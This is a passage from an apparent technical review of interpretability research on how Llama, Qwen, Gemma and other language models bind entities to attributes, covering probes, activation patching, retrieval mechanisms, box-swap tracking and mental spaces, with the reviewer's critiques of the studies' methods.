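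To find the attention heads involved, Dai and colleagues compared two versions of a story. In the original, Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The second version swaps each person's two cities, so Jose was born in Berlin and lives in Austin. The question is still "Sean to Perm, Jose to", but Perm is now Sean's birthplace, so the answer is still Berlin. Only its cell has changed, from (2, 2) to (2, 1). Dai and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from the second version into the first. A head that carried the cell would lower Berlin's score, because cell (2, 1) holds Austin in the original story, while a head that carried only the word "Berlin" would have no effect. A small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had a large effect. Disabling heads in order of their effect, by replacing their outputs with averages, sharply reduced accuracy compared with disabling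 random heads.

### How closely the two models agree

Every experiment came out the same way in both models, but the form of the evidence varies:

| Experiment | Shared result | Basis for comparing the models |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the two indices | Near-perfect fit with few components | R² curves |
| Layer profile | Peak in the middle layers | R² curves |
| Projected grid | Entities along one direction, relations along another | Scatter plots, judged by eye |
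| Decoding across altered stories | R² around 0.8 in Llama, "similarly high" in Qwen | R² for each pair of datasets |
| Map of the plane | Cells in a rough grid | Plots, judged by eye |
| Disruption | Accuracy falls | Accuracy curves |
| Steering | Original answer down, expected answer up | Average logits |
| Head removal | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy curves |

The study therefore provides good evidence that the two models agree in decoding and in the direction of patching effects. Dai and colleagues don't directly measure how similar the arrangement of the twelve cells is in the two models. A researcher could easily do this by correlating the 66 distances between the cells' average activations in Llama with the corresponding distances in Qwen. The layer profiles are also only roughly comparable because the models have different depths.

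The study's most precise accuracy figures come from a third model, Tulu-2-13B, which belongs to the Llama family. In that model, a projection was used to identify which of two people a word such as "female" applies to. It was correct 95% of the time when the text agreed with occupational stereotypes and 94% of the time when the text contradicted them. The study reports no equivalent experiment on Qwen.

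### A grid from grid-shaped labels

Partial least squares finds the directions that best match the labels, and the labels here form a three-by-four grid, so a grid in the plot adds little evidence that the model itself represents one. Suppose a model gave each of the twelve places in the story its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so that all twelve were equally far apart. Partial least squares would combine these directions with weights that match the entity index (−1 for the first entity's four places, 0 for the second's and +1 for the third's), and would do the same for the relation index. Two components would then predict both indices perfectly and the plot would show an exact grid, although the model's representation had eleven dimensions and no grid.

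A small number of components is therefore no evidence that the model's code is low-dimensional. The regression on principal components, which Dai and colleagues plot beside their main result, is more informative. The twelve cell averages would be better still. They would span two dimensions if the code is a flat grid, five if it adds one of three entity vectors to one of four relation vectors (three points span two dimensions and four points span three), and eleven if the twelve places are unrelated.

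Dai and colleagues also replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100. Because partial least squares predicted these nearly as well, they conclude that the activations preserve the order of the cells but not their exact numbers. Yet if the four relations were evenly spaced along one line, a linear fit to 1, 3, 9, 27 could not exceed an R² of 0.84. A separate direction for each relation would better explain scores close to those for 1, 2, 3, 4, and would let any numbering work, in order or not. A scrambled numbering such as 1, 3, 2, 4 would distinguish even spacing from separate directions, because even spacing would limit its R² to 0.64 while separate directions would still allow 1.0.

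For comparison, *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* measured a grid-like code directly, in a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on a retrieval task. In this network, each fact has an address for its combination of entity and relation. The sum of an entity part and a relation part accounted for 99.8% of the variance in these addresses, and patching an address made the network answer with a different fact. A similar figure for Llama 3 and Qwen3 would be much stronger evidence of a shared grid than two plots that look alike.

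### Could the probe be reading position?

If every story gives the first entity's four attributes, then the second's, then the third's, each cell has the same place in every list. That place is p = 4(e − 1) + r, which runs from 1 to 12, where e is the entity index and r is the relation index.

The near-perfect fits for both indices rule out a simple running count. A linear fit on p alone has an R² of about 0.90 for the entity index but only 0.10 for the relation index, because the relation index restarts at 1 with each new entity. But a separate code for each of the twelve places would also give an R² of 1.0 for both indices, so the basic decoding result can't distinguish bindings from places.

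Dai and colleagues altered the stories in ways that do separate them. The shuffled stories keep the first entity's part the same but give the other two entities' attributes in a new order. In their example, the city Eric loves comes first, then his home, his birthplace and the city he dislikes. The reduced stories keep only two of the four attributes for the second and third entities. The separated stories move back and forth between entities, for example by giving the country where each of the three products was made before returning to the first product.

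It is possible to work out how a probe that knew only the place in the list would do if a researcher fitted it on ordinary stories and tested it on these. The table assumes that all stories follow the published examples, and takes the overall R² as the average for the two indices:

| Test stories | Entity index | Relation index | Average | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Near-perfect |
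| Shuffled (order 3, 2, 1, 4) | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.47 | About 0.8 |
| Reduced (relations 1 and 3 only) | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.50 | About 0.8 |
| Separated (one attribute each, then the rest) | 0.00 | −0.87 | −0.43 | Largely stable |

A code for position alone therefore does not explain the results. The separated stories are the strongest evidence against it, because they also break up each entity's block of text, and a probe from one arrangement still worked on the others in both models. Position may still play some part, since the score dropped to about 0.8. That average could also combine 1.0 for the entity index with 0.6 for the relation index, in which case the evidence for the relation half of the grid would be much weaker than for the entity half.

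Dai and colleagues also wrote stories in 13 patterns, in which different entities have different subsets of the four relations. The R² was about 0.95 throughout. Since each pattern has its own fixed sequence of cells, a code for each cell's place in the sequence would also score 1.0 here if a new probe were fitted for each pattern. Testing a probe from one pattern on another gives better evidence, and the probes transferred well except between the simplest patterns and the more complex ones. In the simplest patterns, the entity index and the relation index rise almost together, so a probe can't learn to tell them apart.

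### Order of relations or kind of relation

None of these alterations changes the order in which a story first introduces its relations. In the city stories, all 13 patterns introduce birthplace first, then home, the loved city and the disliked city. So within a domain, "relation index 1" and "birthplace" are the same label. The activation at "Austin" comes just after words such as "was born in" and very likely reflects their meaning. The probe may be detecting that meaning rather than the order.

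Dai and colleagues wrote job stories in which some relations are near-synonyms: Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In the subspace, the coach and the editor formed one group, and the guard and the student another. If the subspace recorded only order, the editor would have been about as close to the guard as to the coach. When they changed the stories so that three relations had one meaning and the fourth another, the groups changed accordingly. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the subspace contains semantic information as well as indices.

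Steering doesn't show whether the models encode relations by meaning or by order, since changing "birthplace" to "home" in the worked example would redirect the answer in the same way as changing "first relation" to "second relation". A test would need stories in the same domain that introduce the relations in different orders. For example, half of them could open with a disliked city.

A code that combines an entity's order with the kind of relation would still work for bindings, because it would pick out one attribute from twelve. But agreement between Llama and Qwen would then be less remarkable. Any competent language model has to represent what "was born in" means, and the two would otherwise share only the numbering of entities, which the simpler box and capital-city lists had already shown.

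### Facts numbered one after another

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that the model's representation of the question may not use a grid. Zhou examined Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, using lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou averaged the change in the activation when the question switches from one fact to another, then added this average to the activation for a question about a new list with new names and foods. With lists of four facts, Qwen answered with the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%, compared with at most 0.01% for random vectors of equal length.

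The vector follows the order of facts rather than the order of people. In a list that begins "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. The activation for a question about Carol was closer to the average for second facts than for third facts. Across all questions where the two orders differ, the order of facts gave the closer match in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama. The vector also follows the order of facts rather than distance in tokens. When filler text made order and distance point to different facts, the answer matched order more often than distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

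Zhou also used lists with two people and two relations, the smallest case of the grid: Alice eats the apple and carries the pear, and Bob eats the plum and carries the peach. In the original order, switching from what Alice eats to what Bob eats means going from fact 1 to fact 3. Zhou then put the facts in two new orders. In one of them, what Alice eats is still fact 1, but what Bob eats is fact 4.

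If the model identified facts by the order of people and of relations, the old vector should still work in that arrangement, since the list still mentions Alice first and eating first. It should fail in the other arrangement, where Bob comes first, so it should succeed up to about half the time overall. Over the two arrangements, it produced the intended answer in only 9.0% of cases in Qwen, while a vector for the new fact numbers did so in 69.7%. The rates were 17.6% and 40.8% in Gemma, and 6.2% and 15.7% in Llama. Llama's rates are lower partly because this state is hard to steer. Even replacing it with the model's own state for the intended question worked in only 29.8% of cases. For changes of relation, the same replacement worked in only 11.8%, too few to tell the two accounts apart.

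A grid that adds an entity part to a relation part makes another prediction: changing the person and changing the relation should add up to changing both. To test this, Zhou compared the sum of the two separate changes with the average joint change:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer, joint change | 68.5% | 57.1% | 26.0% |
| Intended answer, sum of separate changes | 43.8% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
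| Length of the leftover, relative to the joint change | 54% | 59% | 51% |

The sum falls short of the joint change in all three families, and the leftover is more than half as long as the joint change. A single sequence of facts would produce a leftover like this if the facts were unevenly spaced. Suppose four facts sit at 0, 1, 2 and 4 on a line. Moving from the first to the second is a change of 1 and from the first to the third a change of 2, which add up to 3, but moving from the first to the fourth is a change of 4. Zhou used the spacing of facts to predict the direction of the leftover in other arrangements. The cosine between prediction and measurement averaged 0.47 in Qwen, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.46 in Llama, against −0.02 when Zhou shuffled the fact numbers. The sequence of facts therefore explains part of the departure from a grid, but far from all of it.

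These results don't refute the cell study, because the two studies measured different things. Dai and colleagues fitted their subspace to the attributes inside the story, and Zhou looked only at the end of the question. A model could mark each city with its person and relation, then turn a question into the number of the fact it needs. However, Dai and colleagues also steered the last token along their relation direction, and they report that this also worked in the shuffled stories, where the order of facts doesn't match the order of relations. The studies also used different model versions, and Dai and colleagues' question conveys the relation through an example, while Zhou's names it. Testing both sets of vectors on the same rearranged stories would show whether the accounts conflict.

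Zhou's data show something closer to a measured grid, though with different axes. In lists such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David", a question can ask for the one who loves or the one who is loved. Separate averages for every combination of fact number and role explained 82% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. The sum of one part for the fact number and another for the role explained almost as much, at 77%, 58% and 63%. These figures compare three families on a common scale, and they are better evidence of a similar arrangement than the projected plots of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

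### Transfer between domains

A probe trained on the city stories works only partly on jobs, which suggests that Llama does not have one grid for all kinds of content. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, Dai and colleagues found that a probe's R² on a new domain typically falls between 0.45 and 0.8. If a probe predicted the entity index perfectly but had an R² of zero for the relation index, the average would be 0.5, so at the lower end perhaps only the entity index carries over. That would make sense if the relation directions reflect meaning, since a spouse and a birthplace have little in common except that each comes first.

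Dai and colleagues then corrected the activations from the new domain before applying the probe. The correction for the cell (e, r) is

Δ(e, r) = average activation of cell (e, r) in the old domain − average activation of cell (e, r) in the new domain

The correction raised R² in both models. The researchers infer that each domain has its own subspace, but that the subspaces have a consistent structure, so a shift maps one onto another.

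The formula has a separate vector for each cell, so to pick the right one for Berlin, a researcher must already know that Berlin is in cell (2, 2), which is what the probe is meant to predict. Suppose a probe predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four relations in the old domain but 2.5 for all of them in the new one, where it finds no information. The corrections then change the probe's output by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding the right one to each attribute produces 1, 2, 3 and 4 again, and the R² rises from 0 to 1 although the activations contributed nothing.

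Using one correction vector for each pair of domains would avoid the problem. Dai and colleagues' correction must instead differ from cell to cell and carry information about the index, although some of the study's wording suggests that they intended a single vector per pair. In one of their checks, they gave the probe the correction alone, without any activation, and in some pairs of domains it did better than it did with the uncorrected activations. If the correction were the same for every cell, the probe would make the same prediction every time, and a constant prediction has an R² of zero at best.

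Dai and colleagues concede that it may, but they regard this explanation as only partly supported because, for some pairs, such as objects to cities and jobs to cities, the correction alone did worse than the uncorrected activations. That doesn't remove the objection. When two domains already have similar grids, the corrections for the twelve cells will be nearly the same, so they will reveal little by themselves. The corrections make up any difference between the grids by means of the label.

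The other comparisons leave the question open. Corrections with a random direction or a random length did worse, as expected under either account. A matrix fitted to convert activations from one domain to the other also did worse. The matrix receives only the activation, not the cell label, so its poorer result would be expected if much of the correction's success came from the label. But the matrix has nearly 17 million entries, so it could also have done badly because it overfit.

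Dai and colleagues suggest that an activation is the sum of a part for the index and a part for the domain, and that the correction replaces one domain part with another. If that is right, subtracting each domain's overall average would be enough, and this requires neither labels nor a vector for each cell. If this simpler correction raised the R² as much, the claim of a common structure would stand. Until someone reports that result, the uncorrected range of 0.45 to 0.8 is the better estimate of how well Llama's grid carries over from one domain to another.

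### Real text

GPT-4o-mini's stories are tidier than most prose, so Dai and colleagues also tried passages from Re-DocRED, a standard collection of documents annotated with the relations between entities. They numbered the relations in the order the dataset introduces them, averaged the activations of attributes that span several tokens, and fitted the projection on the training documents. Then they used a separate text-similarity model to choose three groups of 50 test passages: the most similar to the training set, the least similar, and those in the middle. In both Llama and Qwen, the more a passage resembled the training documents, the better the projection predicted its indices.

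Dai and colleagues conclude that the code is present in real text when the context is familiar. But real text gives a probe easier clues than the stories do. Their example, a biography of an American politician, lists a date of birth, a nationality, a party and a legislature, in that order. Any city could fill any cell of a city story, but each cell of this biography takes a different kind of attribute. A probe that detected dates and had learned that biographies tend to start with them would get many relation indices right without any representation of binding. It would also do best on passages that resemble its training documents.

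## Retrieving and updating paired items in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The order codes and grids come from short texts in which the pairings never change. Longer lists and texts that move items around show more of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### Three ways to find an answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger work with pairs of texts such as these:

| | First text | Second text |
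|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

A model could find the first answer, "tea", in three ways. In positional retrieval, the activation at the last token of the question encodes that Tim is in the fourth clause, and later layers fetch the item from that clause. In lexical retrieval, the activation holds the name "Tim", and later layers fetch the item paired with that name. In reflexive retrieval, the activation holds a pointer to "tea" itself, and later layers follow it to the word in the text.

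Some questions require the extra step of a pointer. For "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in its clause. The activation at "Tim" therefore can't contain "tea", and a search for the name that goes with "tea" would find nothing there. But the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when "tea" appears again in the question.

On an ordinary run, all three routes produce "tea". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the run on the first. In the second text, Ann is in clause 2 and loves pie. The model should answer "jam" if the copied activation holds "clause 2", "ale" if it holds "Ann", and "pie" if it holds a pointer to "pie". If the model doesn't use the copied activation, the answer stays "tea".

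The answer "pie" could also mean that the copied activation already contained the finished answer. To check this, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word missing from the first text. The model could still answer "cod" if the activation contained the finished answer, but not if it contained only a pointer, which would have nothing to point to in the first text. Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the layer used in their experiments, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier layer therefore carries a pointer, and the model retrieves the word by the next layer.

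### Lists of twenty

With 20 clauses, position almost completely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when the copied activation indicated the first or last clause. When it indicated a clause in the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others followed the lexical or reflexive route. The rest matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the clause that position indicated, so the positional signal still gave the approximate location. Of the other two routes, reflexive retrieval dominates when the answer comes first in its clause, and lexical retrieval dominates when it comes last.

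The number of clauses to keep apart affects the signal more than the number of tokens does. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the list of 20, the results stayed close to those without padding. But with very long filler, up to 500 tokens between clauses, Gemma-2-2B relied less on lexical retrieval, and its positional signal became vaguer in the first half of the text.

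Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found the same boundary with a more automatic method. They patched between pairs of ten-clause texts in Gemma-2-2B, and the positional account predicted the answer in both directions for only 24% of pairs. They then searched for large sets of texts in which the account held for nearly every pair. The search separated questions about clauses 1, 2, 3 and 10 from questions about clauses 4 to 9. This confirms the pattern in Gemma but adds nothing about other families, since the original experiment also used this model.

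Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the three routes in a formula for the score that a model gives to the item in clause i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For 20 clauses the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: w_pos, three that set σ, and 20 weights each for lexical and reflexive retrieval.

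They fitted the formula to patching results for the 8,000 possible combinations of p, l and r, holding some out for testing. The table compares versions of the formula on texts about musicians, in which each clause links a person, a kind of music and an instrument. The score is the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is 1 when they are identical.

| Version of the formula | Gemma-2-2B, answer first | Gemma-2-2B, answer last | Qwen2.5-7B, answer first | Qwen2.5-7B, answer last |
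|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Equal chance for every clause | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The study's headline figure of 95% agreement is the average for Gemma-2-2B over the three possible places of the answer. It does not mean that the formula predicts 95 answers out of 100. Assigning every clause an equal probability already scores about 0.5. Each of the 8,000 distributions is also an average over 150 patched runs, which smooths out differences between individual texts. Still, the older account, in which position alone picks a single clause, scored only 0.44.

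The two columns for each model show the same division of labour in Gemma and Qwen, but also a difference that the study's summary omits. When the answer comes first, removing the reflexive term lowers the score by 0.26 in Gemma but by only 0.08 in Qwen, so Qwen seems to depend much less on the pointer. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each model, so the two share only the form of the formula.

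Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2, four of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1 on lists of boxes and on the musicians, and the plots look alike across families. They ran all ten tasks only on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also reported fits of the formula only for those two models, so there is no Llama figure to compare with the 0.95.

These patching experiments all replaced the whole activation at the last token. The results show that models from three families have the same kinds of information available at that point and use it through similar mechanisms. They don't show that the information lies in a small linear subspace, because copying the whole activation works equally well whatever form the information takes.

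Lee and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence for Llama 3.1-8B. They found separate small subspaces for order and identity inside attention heads. Their method also splits a head's attention score into parts due to order, identity and a remainder. In their example head, identity contributed more than order, and some of the score was due to neither. They did not look for the reflexive pointer.

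### Position encoding and the mix of routes

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of test on 22 models and 29 tasks, again with 20 clauses. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was 1.85 in Qwen2.5-72B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, so position accounted for about 65% of the classified answers in the Qwen model and 37% in the Llama model. So Llama and Qwen share the three routes but can differ considerably in how much they use each.

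The study's main division separates Gemma 2 from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. In every tested model from Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, position was the most common of the three routes. In every tested model from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, either lexical or reflexive retrieval was more common than position, and the ratio fell as low as 0.28 in the smallest Gemma 4. Two models from other developers, Command R7B and SmolLM3, belong with the later Gemma models. The division is not sharp, because the lowest ratio in the first group is 0.59 and the highest in the second is 0.53.

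Enouen and Galhotra attribute the division to how the models encode position. Models in the first group apply rotary position embeddings in the same way in every layer. The others vary the treatment from layer to layer, and some leave out position encoding altogether in certain layers. To test this explanation, Enouen and Galhotra used three versions of a small model that other researchers had trained with the same settings:

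| Version | Positional ratio | Probe accuracy, place in list | Probe accuracy, paired object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding in all layers, all with full view of the text | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| The same, but half the layers see only the last 128 tokens | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| As above, with no position encoding in the full-view layers | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Removing position encoding from the full-view layers halved the ratio. It also made the order of the boxes harder to read with a linear probe, while the paired object stayed as easy to read. Further training on longer texts did not change the pattern. Since the three versions differ only in design, this is good evidence that design can change the mix even when the developer is the same. However, the comparison used only lists of boxes, and all three versions relied mainly on lexical retrieval, so the design strengthened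 an existing preference.

The experiment does not explain Gemma 3's behavior, because Gemma 3 keeps rotary encoding in every layer. Its full-view layers use a slower rotation than its other layers, but Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use that same slower rotation throughout and still rely mainly on position. The small model closest to Gemma 3, the second version in the table, showed no shift away from position. Some other feature of Gemma 3, such as its five limited-view layers for every full-view one, may be responsible.

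The mix also affects which tasks a model does well. The third small model scored 80.8% at finding all the requested values in a long text, compared with 35.0% for the first. But it scored 57.4%, compared with 84.6% for the first, when it had to pick one key among four similar ones that shared two of their four words.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

In all of these texts, a pairing stays the same once the model has read it. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which pairings change. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Then there is an instruction to swap the items in R and S, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

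A model could handle the swap in two ways. It could work out the new contents of all the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, then look up the answer later. Or it could keep the original pairings and apply the swap only when the question comes. Binding IDs are abstract labels that mark which items belong together. In the second case, the rabbit would keep label 1 and the sock label 2, and the swap would redirect a question about Box R from label 1 to label 2.

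Oh and Demberg traced the information in Gemma-2-9B by copying activations between texts that differed in a single item or box. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes affected the answer mainly through tokens after the swap instruction. If the model had built a new list of contents, information about the sock should have reached the answer through the updated box. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model applies the swap at the end of the prompt.

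They also copied the activation at the full stop after the instruction, which affected the answer only for the box in the question. Copying the activation at the final colon had a stronger effect, and for all three boxes. The colon result would be expected on either account, because the activation at the last token determines the answer however the model reached it. The full-stop result is more informative, but a model could also spread an updated list over several tokens of the instruction, and copying the activation at the full stop alone would then miss most of the list.

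Oh and Demberg next used path patching to find the attention heads responsible. This method changes what one head passes to another and leaves the other routes between them unchanged. They found a chain of up to five groups of heads. The early groups mark the boxes' labels and pass on the effect of the swap, the next two determine which label now applies and direct attention to it, and the last raises the score of the item found there. To test the chain, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output. They counted an answer as correct if the right item scored highest among the candidates.

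| Model | Full model | Selected heads only | Random heads only | Number of heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

The table shows that the selected heads, a small fraction of each model's total, are enough for most of its performance. Other heads may perform the same function in the intact model, as Oh and Demberg acknowledge. The random sets are an easy baseline to beat, because a model that has lost about 90% or more of its heads at random could hardly do better than guessing, which gives 0.33 with three items to choose from.

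Some differences between the circuits do not correspond to model family. Pruning removed the entire first group of heads in the chain from the circuits of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, but left some of those heads in the other two models. Patching the attention of the last group raised the score of the item at the alternative location in Gemma-2-9B and lowered it in the other three models.

### Queries and keys in Gemma and Llama

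The families differ most clearly in the heads that direct attention to the right item. Attention depends on how well the query at the current token matches the keys of earlier tokens. If these heads match labels, the query at the final colon and the keys of Box S and the sock should all encode label 2.

This account predicts the results of three interventions. Changing the query from label 2 to label 1 should move attention to the rabbit. Swapping the labels in the keys instead should have the same effect, since the rabbit's key would then have label 2. Doing both should leave attention on the sock, because the query and the sock's key would both have label 1. Feng and Steinhardt's two swaps of binding vectors cancelled out in the same way.

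Oh and Demberg estimated the shifts by averaging queries and keys over 100 texts for each label and taking the differences between the averages. They measured the change in the log ratio of attention to the new label to attention to the original one. A value of 2.66 means the ratio became about 14 times as large.

| Model | Random shift | Query shift | Key shift | Both shifts | Key effect minus query effect |
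|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

In Gemma-2-9B, either the key shift or the query shift alone redirects attention, but applying both nearly cancels the effect. In the Llama models, only the key shift redirects attention, and adding the query shift does not undo it. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma matches queries with keys, whereas Llama relies mainly on the keys.

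The last column, which is not from the study, predicts the effect of the two shifts together. After the keys have exchanged labels, a query shift that would have pulled attention towards the rabbit pulls it back towards the sock, so its effect should be subtracted. For both Llama models, the prediction is within 0.1 of the measured value. The weak query shift therefore explains why the two shifts do not cancel, and the table shows one difference between the families instead of two.

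Llama's queries may carry the label despite the weak query shift. The attention score is a product of query and key, so if a head had the same query for every question, exchanging the keys' labels would move attention the right way for some questions and the wrong way for others. Over an even mix of questions, these effects would roughly cancel. The key shift worked in Llama, so either the mix was uneven or the queries carry the label in a form that the averaged direction failed to capture. Results for each pair of labels would help to distinguish these explanations. Lee and colleagues found matching clusters of queries and keys in Llama 3.1-8B, which suggests that the queries do carry the label, although their texts contained no swaps.

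The contrast is weaker still in the models' answers. Oh and Demberg also measured how far each intervention moved the alternative item's score relative to the correct item's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two shifts together moved this relative score by 1.05, practically the same as the 1.02 for a random shift. In Gemma-2-9B, where attention had returned almost to normal, they moved it by 1.57, against 0.48 for a random shift. Llama-3.1-8B therefore comes closer to full cancellation at the output. Llama-3.2-3B does fit the proposed contrast, with 0.95 for both shifts, 1.03 for the key shift alone and 0.21 for a random shift.

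Much of the redirected attention in Llama went to tokens that hardly affect the answer. Shifting only the keys of the boxes changed attention by 1.59 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.92 in Gemma-2-9B, but barely changed the answer scores in either. Shifting only the keys of the items changed the answer scores by 2.70 in Llama and 4.35 in Gemma. So in both families, patching the labels on the items has a large effect on the answer, while patching the labels on the boxes has almost none.

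Two models per family is a small sample, and the two Gemma models behaved differently. In Gemma-3-12B, the query and key shifts multiplied the attention ratio by only about 1.3, so a combined effect near zero is little evidence that they cancel. The two Gemma models also come from different generations, which fall on opposite sides of the division that Enouen and Galhotra found in how models use position. The case for a Gemma pattern therefore depends on Gemma-2-9B alone. The Llama results are more consistent. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 71% of the questions correctly, but when Oh and Demberg restricted the test to those questions, the combined effect was 1.73, about the same as before. They tested no Qwen model, so it isn't known whether Qwen would resemble Gemma-2-9B or Llama here.

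### Updating while reading or only when asked

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined more complicated changes. Each prompt describes seven boxes, lists up to twelve instructions for adding, removing or moving items, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box.

Tang and colleagues tested whether models keep a running record of all the boxes, in which case a linear probe at the end of the text should be able to read where every item is. They trained one set of probes to locate every item and another to identify only whether each item was in the box being asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model with further training on computer code, the first set correctly located less than 30% of the items mentioned in the text (chance was about 12%), while the second was right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). Results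 for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

Tang and colleagues found little sign that a model stores each box's contents at the instruction that last changed them. In CodeLlama-13B, probes on the activations at the box numbers in the instructions detected 29% of the items in the box, and only 13% of the items they reported as present were really there. Probes at the end of the prompt detected 63% of the items in the box, and 57% of the items they reported as present were really there. Earlier states of a box were not easier to read in earlier layers, which suggests that the model does not process the changes one by one in successive layers.

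These findings fit Oh and Demberg's account, in which the model combines the relevant information once the question appears. But a linear probe would miss a record stored in some other form. CodeLlama-13B is also poor at the task. With one relevant instruction and no worked examples, it named a box's exact contents only 5.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.3% with two worked examples in the prompt but 28.8% with none, and the probes used prompts with none. A model that tracks the boxes more reliably might keep a better record.

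Tang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to activations at the last token and learned which components to copy from one text to another. In both CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B, components chosen to redirect the answer for items in the original description worked about as well for items that an instruction added later, even though the two kinds of statement relied partly on different attention heads. Each model therefore seems to use one linear subspace for the order of both original and added items. The study did not compare the two models' subspaces.

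Removal works less well. In CodeLlama-13B, an instruction to remove an item leaves a tag at the item's token, and the model then tends to suppress that item in every box. Tang and colleagues predicted from this that the model would make mistakes when an instruction named the wrong box. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the item in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag from the activation brought the item back in 66% of these failures for CodeLlama-13B and 59% for Llama-3.1-70B.

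They looked for the same side effect in several Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, using only the ranking of possible next words. In most of them, removing an item from an unrelated box lowered its rank relative to other items, though less than removing it from the box being asked about. This ranking test is the study's only evidence on Qwen. It shows that Qwen models share the side effect, but not that a tag at the item's token causes it or that the models combine the changes only once they reach the question.

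## Beliefs, fictions and hypotheticals in Qwen, Pythia and Falcon

A box has only one set of contents at a time, but many texts give one thing two properties at once:

> In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green.

A model has to store both colours and give the right one for each question. Numbering the entities doesn't help, because both colours belong to the same cup.

Linguists disagree about whether such cases are all of one kind. Formal semantics, which describes meaning with the tools of logic, treats them separately. A hypothetical concerns other possible worlds, while the past tense concerns earlier times in this one. Belief is different again, because someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote novels without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although they are the same man. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that a single operation covers all these cases.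 Phrases such as "in the painting" or "Anna believes" open a mental space, in which the cup can have properties that it lacks in reality. According to *Mental Spaces*, a short online guide to the theory, connectors link the painted cup to the real one, so a speaker can refer to one by mentioning the other.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, tested which view better describes language models. They mainly used Qwen2.5-3B and repeated most experiments on Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B. Their texts used nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. They conclude that each model has one mechanism for selecting among contexts, as Fauconnier's theory would suggest.

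### Two colours at one word

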